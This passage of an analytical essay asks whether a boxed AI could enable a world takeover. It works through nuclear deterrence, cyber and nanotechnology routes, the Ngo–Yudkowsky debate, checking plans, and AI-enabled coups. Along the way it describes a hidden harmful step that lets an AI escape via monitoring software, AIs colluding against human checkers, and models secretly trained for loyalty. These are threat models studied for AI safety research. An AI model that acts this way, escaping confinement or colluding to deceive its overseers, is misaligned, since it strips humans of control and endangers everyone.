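*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026) suggests that AI's effect on deterrence may be the most important question in geopolitics. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks whether AGI will break the system that has kept the superpowers from going to war with each other. The stakes for premise 2 are high. Winter-Levy argues that if deterrence holds, even a country with a large lead in AI won't necessarily be able to dominate its nuclear-armed rivals. If AI undermines deterrence, that country could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce them.

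Deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to eliminate this capability. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications between its leaders and its launch crews, or shoot down the missiles it fires in return.

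To destroy the weapons, the attacker would have to find every nuclear-armed submarine in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar is little use underwater, and the submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but somebody would have to build and maintain the sensors, some of them in hostile waters. The defender could respond with something as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing recordings of a submarine.

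AI seems better suited to finding missile launchers that travel by road, since that mostly means recognising patterns in satellite images. But here too the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads and building dummy launchers.

The attacker needs near-certainty and can't rehearse. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the chance against each weapon is 99.9%, the figure rises to 74%, which leaves about one chance in four of nuclear retaliation. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, which could raise or lower the attacker's odds. One mistake in the AI's method might leave a whole class of weapons intact, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

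Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leadership was dead.

Missile defence is harder still. Defenders have under thirty minutes to hit objects moving at twenty times the speed of sound, and decoys are much cheaper than interceptors. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect shield could smuggle its weapons in instead.

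Fearon also tries to identify things that even a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It also couldn't forecast the course of a war that depends on countless events nobody has recorded. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming attack may be intractable for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

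Fearon grants one exception, which is that an AI could get around deterrence if it could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be a fairly minor worry. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can shift people's views on policy better than champion debaters can, but that is far from mind control. A boxed AI also couldn't talk to foreign leaders unless its operators passed on its messages.

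Some strategists think an attack could be worthwhile even if a few enemy weapons survived, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This view has long influenced American policy. People who accept Yudkowsky's framework might tolerate even greater losses, since they would be comparing them with extinction. But retaliation would also destroy much of what the operators need to police the rest of the world, so they may be unable to govern it even if they are willing to accept the losses.

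### The case that deterrence could fail

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming attacks have been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make them cheaper. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend only a tenth as much. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The country with the better AI could then afford fleets of satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

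More accurate missiles might also weaken the moral objection to using them. Pimpale estimates that a disarming attack with small enough warheads could kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. The rival could build more weapons in response, but each one might cost more to build than to counter.

SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a related scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 in that scenario, governments have technology they didn't expect until the end of the century, and the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines has not yet gone on its first deployment.

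Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very rapid improvement in AI could change their conclusion. They think this depends on whether a leading country can turn progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it can, its rivals may be vulnerable for a time. They might not even know it, because a country can hide a big improvement in how it analyses the data it already collects more easily than it can hide sensors covering the ocean.

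That last possibility favours the proposal most. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. If a boxed AI could find every hidden launcher and submarine in that data, a nuclear power could attack with missiles it already has, needing only answers from the AI. But the president would have to believe the AI. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling the president that a system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. No one could test this claim without starting the war, and the rival might have arranged its decoys to fool an AI.

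Deterrence would probably survive long enough to defeat the plan. The strongest argument that it wouldn't depends on a decade of cheaper manufacturing, and the commenter's operators have two years at most. Other countries will also be preparing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to develop ways of countering its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons instead of counting on winning the race. But nobody can rule out a jump in AI sudden enough to defeat such preparations.

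### How fast AI could expand industry

If the operators need factories, the AI might help build them faster. Nobody knows how much faster, though Pimpale's estimate of a tenfold saving is one of the few concrete ones.

Pimpale supports this with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration another 21% or 22%. AI might eventually do most of that work. The remaining 31% to 51% was the direct cost of what they sold, which includes materials, parts, technicians' wages and some office work.

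Removing research and administration entirely would make these companies' products only two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, the direct costs would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale thinks they could, because the suppliers' prices also include a lot of research. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand. This is plausible, but AI would have to change the whole supply chain, not just the company that has the box.

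Fearon is more doubtful. An AI might have a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, but people would still have to set up production and teach an army to use the drones. This takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and don't tell each other everything they know.

The hardware engineer who mentioned the Medallion fund also said that, in their experience, thinking of a solution is probably less than 1% of the work of making it function. The rest is building it, finding out why it fails and trying again. Ordinary electronic parts can take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and a new batch of chips can take 14 to 24 weeks to make. An AI could help with the failures too, so the 1% figure probably understates what it could contribute. But it can't make the parts arrive sooner unless somebody changes how the suppliers work.

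Growth could still become fast if machines made more machines. If the operators started with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity and everyone else stood still, they would need about ten doublings to catch up. This would take ten years if their capacity doubled every year, which is faster than any large economy has ever grown, or ten months if it doubled every month. The takeover plan needs a rate close to monthly doubling, or else an owner who already has a large share of the world's industry.

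### Software needs no factory

Software is an exception, because the design is the product. If a boxed AI writes a program that disables an enemy's computers, nobody has to refine anything or hire a workforce.

Jim Mitre of RAND described a similar possibility when he told the Senate that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was an AI so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's defences that it could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" and leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack (The Washington Times, 2025). GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a hardened test network makes such a strike easier to imagine than it was in 2025.

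Taking over the world would require more than disabling computers, though. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack on a nuclear power's communications would mainly give the attacker time to do everything else. States keep their most important systems off the internet and have backups that work differently.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, targeted one type of machine in one known place. It probably took two governments to build and deliver, and it destroyed perhaps 10% of the centrifuges, by the estimate the hardware engineer cites. A pivotal act would have to reach every AI project in the world, including any with unconnected spare chips in a warehouse. Software can erase a lot of data, but it usually can't destroy hardware, so people who still have the hardware can start again.

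### Why nanotechnology is the comparison

The post's author guessed that Yudkowsky cares about nanobots because self-replicating machines could create a bigger difference in power for less physical investment. If so, nanotechnology would solve the problem that makes the bomb design useless.

Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram and takes an hour to copy itself. After 60 hours, or 60 doublings, it would have become about a tonne of machines. Nobody knows how long real copying would take, and growth would slow as energy or materials ran short. But the owner wouldn't need huge industrial plants like those at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Once a laboratory had made the first working machine, that machine and its copies would make the rest, so the owner could turn the AI's answer into physical power at very little cost.

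This is the background to Yudkowsky's plan to melt the world's GPUs. In the debate he published with Ngo, he described building self-replicating machines that survive in the open air and using them only to melt GPUs. Limiting them to that task would be hard, because machines operating all over the world would encounter a huge variety of situations, and their designer would have to make them behave correctly in every one.

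He doesn't intend to do it. He uses the example because it is about as powerful, and about as far outside what politicians would consider, as a pivotal act needs to be. Because he doesn't endorse his public example, he can reassure people who are outraged by it.

Yudkowsky also thinks designing nanomachines is one of the less dangerous things to ask of a superintelligence, though still lethal if it goes wrong. He thinks it is more dangerous to have an AI write the code for other AIs or model human psychology in great detail, and that solving alignment would require both.

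### Whether anyone could build it from a design

Drexler made the scientific case for nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*. Living cells are a sort of existence proof, since they are full of molecular machines and make copies of themselves. Drexler argued that engineers could do better by using stiffer, more strongly bonded materials than cells' folded proteins. Yudkowsky finds this convincing, and has written that the resulting machines would be to bacteria what airplanes are to birds. The analogy is also apt in a way he may not have intended, because airplanes outperform birds at many things but cannot reproduce.

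Even if such machines are possible, the operators would have to build the first working one from a design. A LessWrong commenter who runs a company trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology thinks this would take years of laboratory work that no AI could skip by thinking harder.

The commenter's main reason is that the calculations aren't good enough. Simulating molecules exactly takes far too much computing power, so chemists use approximations. A common one leaves out some of the weak forces between molecules that nearly every efficient design for nanomachines relies on. Researchers have used simulations that need less computing power to predict the reactions needed, and got very precise answers that turned out to be wrong in the laboratory. An AI that couldn't run experiments wouldn't know which of its approximations to distrust. Published results wouldn't settle the question, since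 many of them don't replicate. The commenter compared the problem to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding behind their back, which doesn't get easier with a billion years to think.

Another commenter disagreed. They imagined 10,000 of the best human scientists with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and practically no experiments, and gave them about a 40% chance of success. They thought that if something is physically possible, it is very hard to rule out that enough intelligence could achieve it. There is also some evidence that the calculations are improving. The founder of the nanotechnology company mentioned a machine-learning model trained on simulations of crystals that predicted the chemistry of liquids and gases very well, even though it had never trained on them.

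The founder's position seems stronger for the near future, because they have tried to do the work and their objection is about missing facts, which cleverness can't always supply. But the other commenter is right that nobody has shown that it's impossible, and a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people do.

A boxed AI couldn't do these experiments itself, so its operators would have to do them and report the results. According to the founder, no laboratory in the world could do them without years of preparation. The operators would therefore need money, equipment and time, which weakens the contrast with nuclear weapons, at least until the first machine works.

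An AI wouldn't have to be outside a box to design nanotechnology. The commenter in the original thread compared a boxed AI that picks stocks and designs warheads with an unboxed AI that designs nanobots, but what an AI designs and whether it is confined are separate choices. People could box the nanotechnology designer, which is roughly what *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* proposes to do with its yes-or-no questions. They could also leave the stock-picker unboxed, as banks already do with simple trading programs.

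Some of the danger the commenter wanted to avoid therefore comes from leaving the AI unboxed, not from the nanobots. But boxing the AI that designs the nanobots would protect people only until somebody built them. Unlike a missile, which stays where it is until a person launches it, a self-replicating machine carries on by itself.

### What each route would do to the box

Every route to a takeover needs something besides answers, and the operators' efforts to supply it would affect the box in different ways.

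**Trading** weakens the AI's confinement the least. The AI needs a steady supply of market data, but it can reply with just a few numbers indicating what to buy. However, the operators would only gain money, which would still leave them far from controlling the world.

**A larger nuclear arsenal** needs uranium, industrial plants and a government's protection. The AI could stay in a very strict box, mainly because it would contribute little beyond the design.

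**A disarming attack** would weaken the box much more. Launchers and submarines move, so a month-old answer would be useless. The AI would need a live feed of a superpower's intelligence data, which would teach it a great deal about the outside world, and people would have to act on its replies within minutes or hours. A low-bandwidth oracle could still work in principle, since it takes only about 20 bits to pick out one square from a million on a map. But the operators would have to launch nuclear weapons without time to check whether it had named the right square.

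**Cyberattacks** make it hard to separate answering from acting. The AI would need to know a lot about a particular network to write a program that works on it, and would probably have to revise the program as the defenders responded. A long program also leaves many choices to the AI. If the operators run it on other people's computers without understanding it, the AI's program is acting in the world without supervision, which may be hard to distinguish from an escape.

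**Expanding industry** requires the AI, though still confined, to work as a consultant, answering questions all day from engineers in hundreds of factories. Withholding facts about the world from it would be pointless, and thousands of ordinary employees, rather than a few trained guards, would read its replies.

**Nanotechnology** needs the fewest factories, but it requires a long series of experiments. The AI would choose each experiment and learn from the results, so the operators would have to let information flow both ways for months or years. They would also carry out the AI's suggestions themselves, using materials whose behavior they don't understand. The experiments are necessary because nobody knows enough to write a complete specification in advance. If somebody could write one, a yes-or-no oracle could avoid much of this.

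Answers alone would be most likely to be enough for a nuclear superpower that used them to suddenly get far better at interpreting intelligence it had already collected. It would already have the missiles, soldiers and industry, unlike the person in the thread, who has a trillion dollars and a missile design. But it could test the AI's answer only by starting the war, and it could lose its own cities if the answer was wrong.

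## Are plans safer when people carry them out?

Suppose a boxed AI never reaches a network, never talks a guard into releasing it, and affects the world only through answers that its operators read and act on. If it is misaligned, it could still do a great deal of harm, because the operators might carry out a harmful plan for it. How much their involvement protects them depends on whether they would notice something wrong with the plan.

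### An AI that only writes plans down

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in the second session of their debate. Ngo began with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that interprets what the eyes see. It does something very impressive, but it recognises patterns and doesn't pursue goals. Yudkowsky agreed, and said it is no coincidence that no animal is just a visual cortex. Ngo then asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but never acts on them, and only writes them down for people to read.

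Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to write down. If it searches through possible courses of events and picks those whose results score highly, its output pushes the world toward those results, whoever carries out the plans. For example, a superintelligence that designs nanomachines might send DNA sequences directly to a laboratory that makes proteins, or people might read the sequences and retype them into an email. He saw no obvious reason why retyping them would make anyone safer.

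He had earlier tried to explain the danger by imagining a faulty time machine that emits whatever output will lead to more paperclips. It has no mind, so it doesn't want anything or dislike anyone, but if the best way to get paperclips involves the deaths of its builders, it will emit the output that kills them. The idea came from a story he never published, in which a time loop kills the people who built the time machine because they would otherwise have prevented the loop.

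Reading the output first wouldn't help the builders much. The machine selects outputs by their eventual results, which depend partly on how people react when they read them. An output that alarmed its readers would lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine wouldn't emit it.

A real AI would be much weaker than the time machine. Yudkowsky pointed out that the time machine could pick winning lottery numbers and a superintelligence couldn't. An AI would have to predict how its readers would react, and it might get this wrong, particularly if it knew little about people. Human readers are therefore some protection against an AI, though none against the time machine.

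Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real worry was about training. If people train an AI by rating its plans, it may learn to write plans that get good ratings rather than plans that are good. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a problem, but he wanted to make a point that didn't depend on it. Even if the operators got exactly the planner they asked for, its plans would still be powerful ways of forcing a particular outcome. He said the danger comes from the work people want done, however they get it done.

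Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, expanded on this in notes he wrote afterwards. He imagined a plan for founding a company that would make almost anyone who followed it rich and admired, whatever obstacles came up. To be that reliable, the plan would need ways to overcome them, such as a method for analysing competitors' psychology better than any human could and exploiting their weaknesses. Soares thought people should find such a plan frightening wherever it came from. They could be fairly sure that it would force events toward some target, but not that the target was the one they wanted.

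This argument is convincing for plans as powerful as the one Soares describes. He suspected that Ngo would accept it and reply that people should use weaker plans to save the world. But the operators in the takeover proposal can't easily give that reply, because they need a plan that works while several governments are trying to defeat it.

### The planner for hypothetical situations

Ngo next proposed a system that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. Given a hypothetical situation, the system would return a plan that would work if the situation were real, but it wouldn't be trying to achieve anything in the real world.

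Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent thing to build and that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Apart from the risk that somebody would give it the real world as the hypothetical situation, he worried that training might not produce the system Ngo described. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, but it didn't produce people who care only about that, and training an AI on hypothetical problems might likewise produce one that also cares about other things. He also thought that an answer that could kill its readers or corrupt their minds in an imaginary situation might do the same to its real readers.

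Soares objected, on behalf of people who might read the debate later, that the hypothetical planner describes plans that would work if somebody carried them out, while the frightening kind of AI carries out its plans itself. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference, but said that adding one line of code to feed the planner's output to something that acts would turn it into the frightening kind.

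A box is largely a way to stop anyone from adding a line of code that carries out the AI's plans. Human operators carry them out instead, and unlike the code, they can read a plan and refuse. This is a much weaker safeguard if they approve every plan because they can't tell good ones from bad ones.

Ngo suggested making the plans easier to judge by having the AI give only a short, high-level description, which would leave less room for details that manipulate the people who carry it out. Yudkowsky answered that he could write a perfectly safe program of this kind himself, one that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" If a short plan is more useful than that, he said, the AI must have understood a lot of complicated things to find it, and the plan will be dangerous if the AI was steering toward an outcome its operators didn't want.

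Ngo's suggestion still has some value for a takeover. If the AI supplied only a broad strategy and people worked out the details, the AI couldn't hide a flaw in those details. But the people would have to be good enough at war and government to work them out, and the strategy itself might be harmful.

### The argument step by step

The case against relying on human operators comes down to three steps:

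1. The operators need the AI because they couldn't have found the plan themselves, so the plan depends on something they don't know.
2. Because they don't know it, they can't fully check what the plan will do.
3. So whether the plan is safe depends on what the AI was aiming at when it chose the plan.

Yudkowsky makes roughly this argument in *AGI Ruin*. He concludes that if an AGI's output could save the world but would be unsafe to use unchecked, people couldn't check it well enough to use it safely. He regards this as another version of his claim that no weak pivotal act exists. He argues that an AI whose actions in a field you can fully foresee must be much weaker than you in that field, since you couldn't even foresee everything a hostile human of your own ability might do.

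He illustrates the problem with an air conditioner. If you showed the complete and correct design to people in the thirteenth century, they still wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. A misaligned AI might therefore be able to show its operators the whole plan without lying.

Whether operators can check a takeover plan depends partly on whether it relies on something they don't know. People can fail to find an answer even though they know all the relevant facts. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives factoring as an example. Someone who can't find the prime factors of a very large number knows enough about multiplication but can't search through enough possibilities. If a takeover plan were similarly a clever combination of facts that every intelligence agency already had, the AI's operators might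 well be able to check it.

Parts of the plan could be like that. But the plan would also depend on predictions about what generals, governments and markets will do under conditions that have never occurred, and nobody can check such predictions by calculation. The AI would be most useful for these judgments, so the argument's starting point seems right for the most important parts of the plan.

The operators might be able to check the plan without fully understanding it. People rarely foresee everything that even their own plans will do, and the operators only need to know that this one won't be catastrophic. They could also learn what it does by trying it on a small scale. Someone in the thirteenth century who was puzzled by a design for an air conditioner could build it, switch it on and feel the cold air. They would learn what it did without knowing why it worked, and they would have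 risked only one room. The operators' ignorance is therefore a much bigger problem when they can't run a small trial first.

If people carried out the plan, safety would depend only partly on the AI's aims. An AI with good intentions can still make a mistake that kills everyone. A misaligned AI may also have no reason to do harm, as with BoMAI, which can't gain anything from what happens after its operator leaves the room. Or the AI may have little choice about what to say, as when the operators insist on the alphabetically first design that meets their specification. Its aims matter most when it cares about the outside world and has a lot of freedom in choosing its answer. Asking for a takeover plan gives it that freedom, so the operators would have to rely on it not caring about the outside world, which is very hard to confirm from outside.

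Ngo thought a plan might have one component that helps the people who carry it out and another that works against them, and that training could make the second component small. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and keeping only the good part. He thought people make this distinction but the AI doesn't, because an AI looking for a way to reach some result has no reason to treat nanomachines and human readers as different kinds of thing when both are steps toward that result.

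### Whether judging is easier than producing

Many people reject the claim that the operators couldn't check the plan. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls it "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He says that in practice, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development.

People discussing the post gave many examples of things that are easier to check than to produce. Confirming that general relativity explains the known observations is far easier than coming up with the theory. Testing a computer chip is easier than designing and making one, and a mediocre computer scientist can often recognise an important new idea that they would never have had. Wei adds in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers might need years to write the code behind a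 website like Instagram, but people can quickly check whether it works.

Christiano was discussing AIs that contribute to alignment research, not defending plans to take over the world. He thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. He also expects early AIs to do impressive projects by learning small tasks with quick feedback and then combining them in large collaborations that would at first include many people. Those people could check the work piece by piece.

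John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this question explains most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he guesses that Christiano believes solutions are generally easy to check. If Wentworth believed that too, he would think it made sense to hand alignment research to AI. He would also expect the world to contain far fewer easy improvements, presumably because people would already have noticed what was wrong with the things they use. Ergonomic problems are a typical example of flaws that are hard to notice. Anybody can check that a keyboard types, but someone might use it for years before realising that it is hurting their wrists.

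It may still be easier to notice the flaw in a keyboard than to design a better one, and that is all Christiano's comparison requires. But the operators also need to finish checking the plan before other groups build an AGI. If a plan takes a thousand years of human work to produce and ten years to check, checking is a hundred times easier but still takes too long.

Another objection is that people judge how easy checking is by puzzles like sudoku, which are popular partly because their answers are easy to check. The halting problem works the opposite way, since it is easier to write a program that stops than to tell whether someone else's program will stop. Suppose you ask for a program that stops and get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops if it finds one. You would need to solve a deep problem in mathematics to check it.

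If people can't check an AI's answer, they can tell it to try again, as one participant in these discussions pointed out. They don't need to be able to check every possible answer, only to get one they can check. This works as long as they realise when they don't understand an answer, so the dangerous answers are the ones they feel sure about but have misjudged.

Such answers exist even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. The faulty router settings in AISI's Zero Energy range are a more recent example. A misaligned AI could deliberately look for such mistakes. Users of Wei's website, for example, can see that it works but not whether it also sends their passwords to someone.

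A defender of Christiano's view replied that it is probably harder to design a chip that only looks useful than to design a useful one, and that it is easier still to follow an explanation of what is wrong with the fake one. This seems right about chips, because people can run them. It is less clear for plans, because a harmful plan can be nearly identical to a good one.

The reply does suggest using a second AI as a critic, an idea Jan Leike describes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People will struggle to evaluate a whole codebase written by a language model, because they are bad at finding subtle bugs. If another model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is one. The operators of a boxed AI could ask a critic for the worst step in every plan. They would rely on the critic to find and report the flaw, but they would no longer need to find it themselves.

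Without such help, readers may give an AI credit for making many claims, whether or not they are accurate, as participants in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seem to have done. Operators would have more time than those participants and much more reason to be careful. But a plan for taking over the world would contain thousands of claims, and a reader impressed by their number is not really checking them.

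### What people can check

How far the operators can trust an answer depends a lot on what kind of answer it is.

Formal proofs are the easiest to check, because a small program can rule out the kind of mistake that Kempe made, but nobody has found a theorem that would help much with a takeover.

People can test some designs, such as a missile, on a small scale. After 300 successful tests in a row, the operators can be fairly sure that the missile fails less than 1% of the time under the test conditions. But the tests wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in extreme cold, or guidance software that behaves differently when hundreds of missiles are in the air at once. Some other designs aren't safe to test even on a small scale. For example, a single self-replicating machine might keep copying itself if the test went wrong.

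**Trading advice** can be tested quickly. Someone guessing at random whether each of 400 shares will rise or fall would get about 200 right, and rarely more than 220. An adviser who is right 55% of the time would average 220, so the operators could start to recognise real skill after a few hundred trades. They could also limit the loss on any trade to 1% of their money, so one piece of treacherous advice would cost them no more than that.

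A record of profits shows only that the AI is good at making money. A misaligned AI might choose, from many equally profitable investments, those that fund a company likely to build a more dangerous AI. The operators would see the profits and have no reason to object. With $1 trillion to invest, the AI could do more harm this way than through the occasional bad trade.

**Strategic plans that people can try only once** are the hardest to check. They can't be tested first, rehearsing them would alert the countries they are aimed at, and by the time the result is known, it is too late to choose a different plan. It is also hard to train an AI to make good ones, because developers would probably have to reward plans that people find convincing, as with BoMAI. That would encourage the AI to become good at getting its plans approved, which is what Ngo guessed Yudkowsky was worried about.

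The stock-picker in the original thread produces designs and trades, so its operators could check much of its output, but they could test their own campaign plan only once.

### A long plan with one harmful step

Suppose the AI gives its operators a takeover plan with 200 steps, and 199 of them do just what they appear to do. The operators make money, build weapons, win the war and start looking for hidden AI projects. Step 140 is to install an AI-written monitoring program in every large data centre in the world. The program detects banned AI training. It also borrows a little computing power from each data centre so that its copies can compare findings.

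The operators test the program carefully. They hide some fake AI projects in ten data centres and install the program, which finds every one. It works even better in a test with a hundred data centres, so they install it everywhere. Once a few thousand data centres are connected, the program has enough computing power to run a copy of the AI, and it starts one. The AI is now outside its box and running on most of the world's large computers.

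The trials didn't reveal this because the harm needed more computing power than any trial provided. The program really was excellent at monitoring, so it didn't have to recognise that it was being tested or pretend to be something else. Larger trials wouldn't have helped much, because the first one big enough to reveal the danger would also have released the AI.

The operators might do better to study the plan on paper, but the harm could come from a combination of steps. For example, step 60 might connect all the data centres' emergency shutdown systems to one network, for good reasons, and step 140 might then give the AI's program access to that network. Neither step is alarming by itself. A plan with 200 steps has 19,900 pairs of steps, and if a reviewer needs ten minutes for each pair, 20 people could check them all in about four weeks. But it has 1,313,400 groups of three, which would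 take a hundred people about a year at the same speed. The operators may have only two years for the whole takeover.

The operators wouldn't need to check every combination if they knew which steps gave the AI the most freedom. Long programs are obvious candidates. People could write the monitoring program themselves, using the AI's ideas but none of its code, which might well prevent the disaster in the example. But the operators would need to do the same wherever the AI had supplied something they didn't understand, and each replacement would make the plan slower and less effective.

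The two sides probably disagree most about how strong a plan can be if people keep only the parts they understand. Christiano thinks people can understand far more than they can invent, so such a plan could still be much better than their own. Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't be strong enough to stop everyone else. The gap between what people can invent and what they can understand is large in physics and engineering, but nobody knows how large it is for world conquest, which nobody has achieved.

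### What a box still provides

Even if operators can't fully check a plan, they are better off with a boxed AI than with one that acts by itself.

People who carry out an AI's plan have time to think about it first. An AI acting for itself might finish before anyone understood what it was doing, whereas a boxed AI has to wait while its operators spend a month studying its answer. This delay is most useful before the war starts. Afterwards the operators' enemies will respond, the original plan will go out of date, and the operators will keep going back to the AI for new instructions. Soares pointed out that an AI and a group of people who keep revising their plan together are still, in effect, following a plan that steers toward a target. Every revision gives a misaligned AI another chance to get around an obstacle, and the operators' doubts may be one of the obstacles.

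The operators can also refuse a plan, which protects them well against honest mistakes. Suppose one plan in ten is harmful, and the reviewers catch 90% of the harmful plans and approve all the good ones. Only about 1% of the approved plans will be harmful. But if the AI is misaligned and every plan it writes is harmful, each plan has a 10% chance of getting past the reviewers. If they ask for up to 20 plans, the chance that they approve one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Asking an untrustworthy AI to try again mostly gives it more chances to fool them. They would do better to stop using the AI after one clearly treacherous plan, but an operator who thinks the world is about to end may find that hard.

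People can also compare answers from several AIs. If five separately trained AIs all give the same prime factors, people can be confident in the answer. But five good strategists might suggest five different campaigns, so disagreement between the AIs about a plan wouldn't show that any of them was lying. Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently advanced AIs to cooperate with each other against people. For example, an AI that checks designs might approve a harmful design from another AI in return for a share of what that AI gains. He thinks only AIs that can reliably predict each other could cooperate this way, which rules out human-level AIs. A weaker AI checker is therefore less likely to collude, but it is also less likely to understand the plan.

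A boxed AI can't do anything itself, so if its operators lose confidence halfway through and stop, the plan stops too, unless they have already released something that runs by itself, such as a self-replicating machine or the monitoring program in step 140. Using human inspectors to look for hidden AI projects would be slower and would probably miss more of them, but people could still change their minds about the AI's advice.

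## What the people in control might do, and how others would respond

If the box works, the AI can't take over the world, but the people who read its answers may be able to. They decide what to ask, what to do with the answers and when to stop.

The proposal appeared in a comment on *Re: Attempted Gears Analysis*, which expresses more concern about people misusing AI than about accidents. The post suggests that some AI designs are safe when built correctly and don't work when built incorrectly, so a careless builder would end up with a useless but harmless machine. The machines that worked would do what their owners wanted, and the post expresses concern that some owners would use them to take over the world "for selfish purposes". The commenter had in mind an operator who wants to save the world, but one who only wants to rule it could get the same weapon designs and stock tips from the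 same AI.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, studies how a few people could use AI to seize control of a country. Davidson also discussed it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage coups without AI. Coup leaders need soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and either group can defeat a coup by refusing. If AI does their work, fewer people can stop a coup this way.

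The study describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AIs that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve that person while appearing to serve everyone. Models that help build their successors could pass this loyalty on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion or designing weapons, and use it before anyone else has anything similar.

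The operators of a boxed AI would rely on being the only people with access to it. They couldn't have the AI command an army or run a ministry, because it would then no longer be boxed, so they would still need many human helpers, who could refuse.

Davidson and his colleagues write about taking over one country, but that could be the first step toward taking over the world. A private group that seized a superpower's government would gain the missiles, soldiers and industry that a boxed AI can't supply.

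*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has made some coups more plausible. Coups have succeeded with very few troops when the plotters chose their moment well and nobody blocked them. Once armies depend on autonomous weapons, plotters might decide the outcome of a constitutional crisis by hacking enough of these weapons, disabling some and taking control of others. According to the post, this feels like a near-term threat now that a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. A commenter on the post thought such coups would require technology weaker than superintelligence, which gives some support to their idea that an AI could help people take power before it could do everything else.

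Anthropic didn't release Mythos to the public. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase so that they could repair their systems before others had similar models. The post describes this as sensible, but points out that one private company was deciding who could defend themselves, with no agreed rules for that decision. It also predicts that plotters will pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls the best AI. A boxed AI that made a takeover possible would be an even more attractive target. Even if its builders were entirely trustworthy, a general, a president or a colleague could take it from them.

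One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* noted that a successful coup would at least be good news about alignment, because the AIs would have seized a country and then handed it to the person who asked for it. But the commenter thought that an attempted coup would also make it much easier for misaligned AIs to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AIs to seize it and couldn't easily keep them under human control while they did. A box reduces this danger as long as people carry out the plan themselves, but the danger returns if the operators start to replace reluctant soldiers with machines.

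### Safeguards that a takeover would have to remove

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, including the company's own executives. They want developers to check models for secret loyalties, disclose what the models can do, and share the strongest capabilities with several independent groups. They also want governments to bar official AI systems from serving the head of state personally.

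Operators planning a takeover need an AI that will help with conquest, so they can't train it to refuse. They also couldn't share it with independent groups without losing their lead, or disclose what it could do without showing their rivals what to attack.

An AI that understands warheads and share prices but not people is the easiest kind to box, because it doesn't know enough to manipulate its guards. It is also the hardest kind to train to refuse its owner's harmful requests. It wouldn't know what a coup is, so it couldn't recognise a request to help with one.

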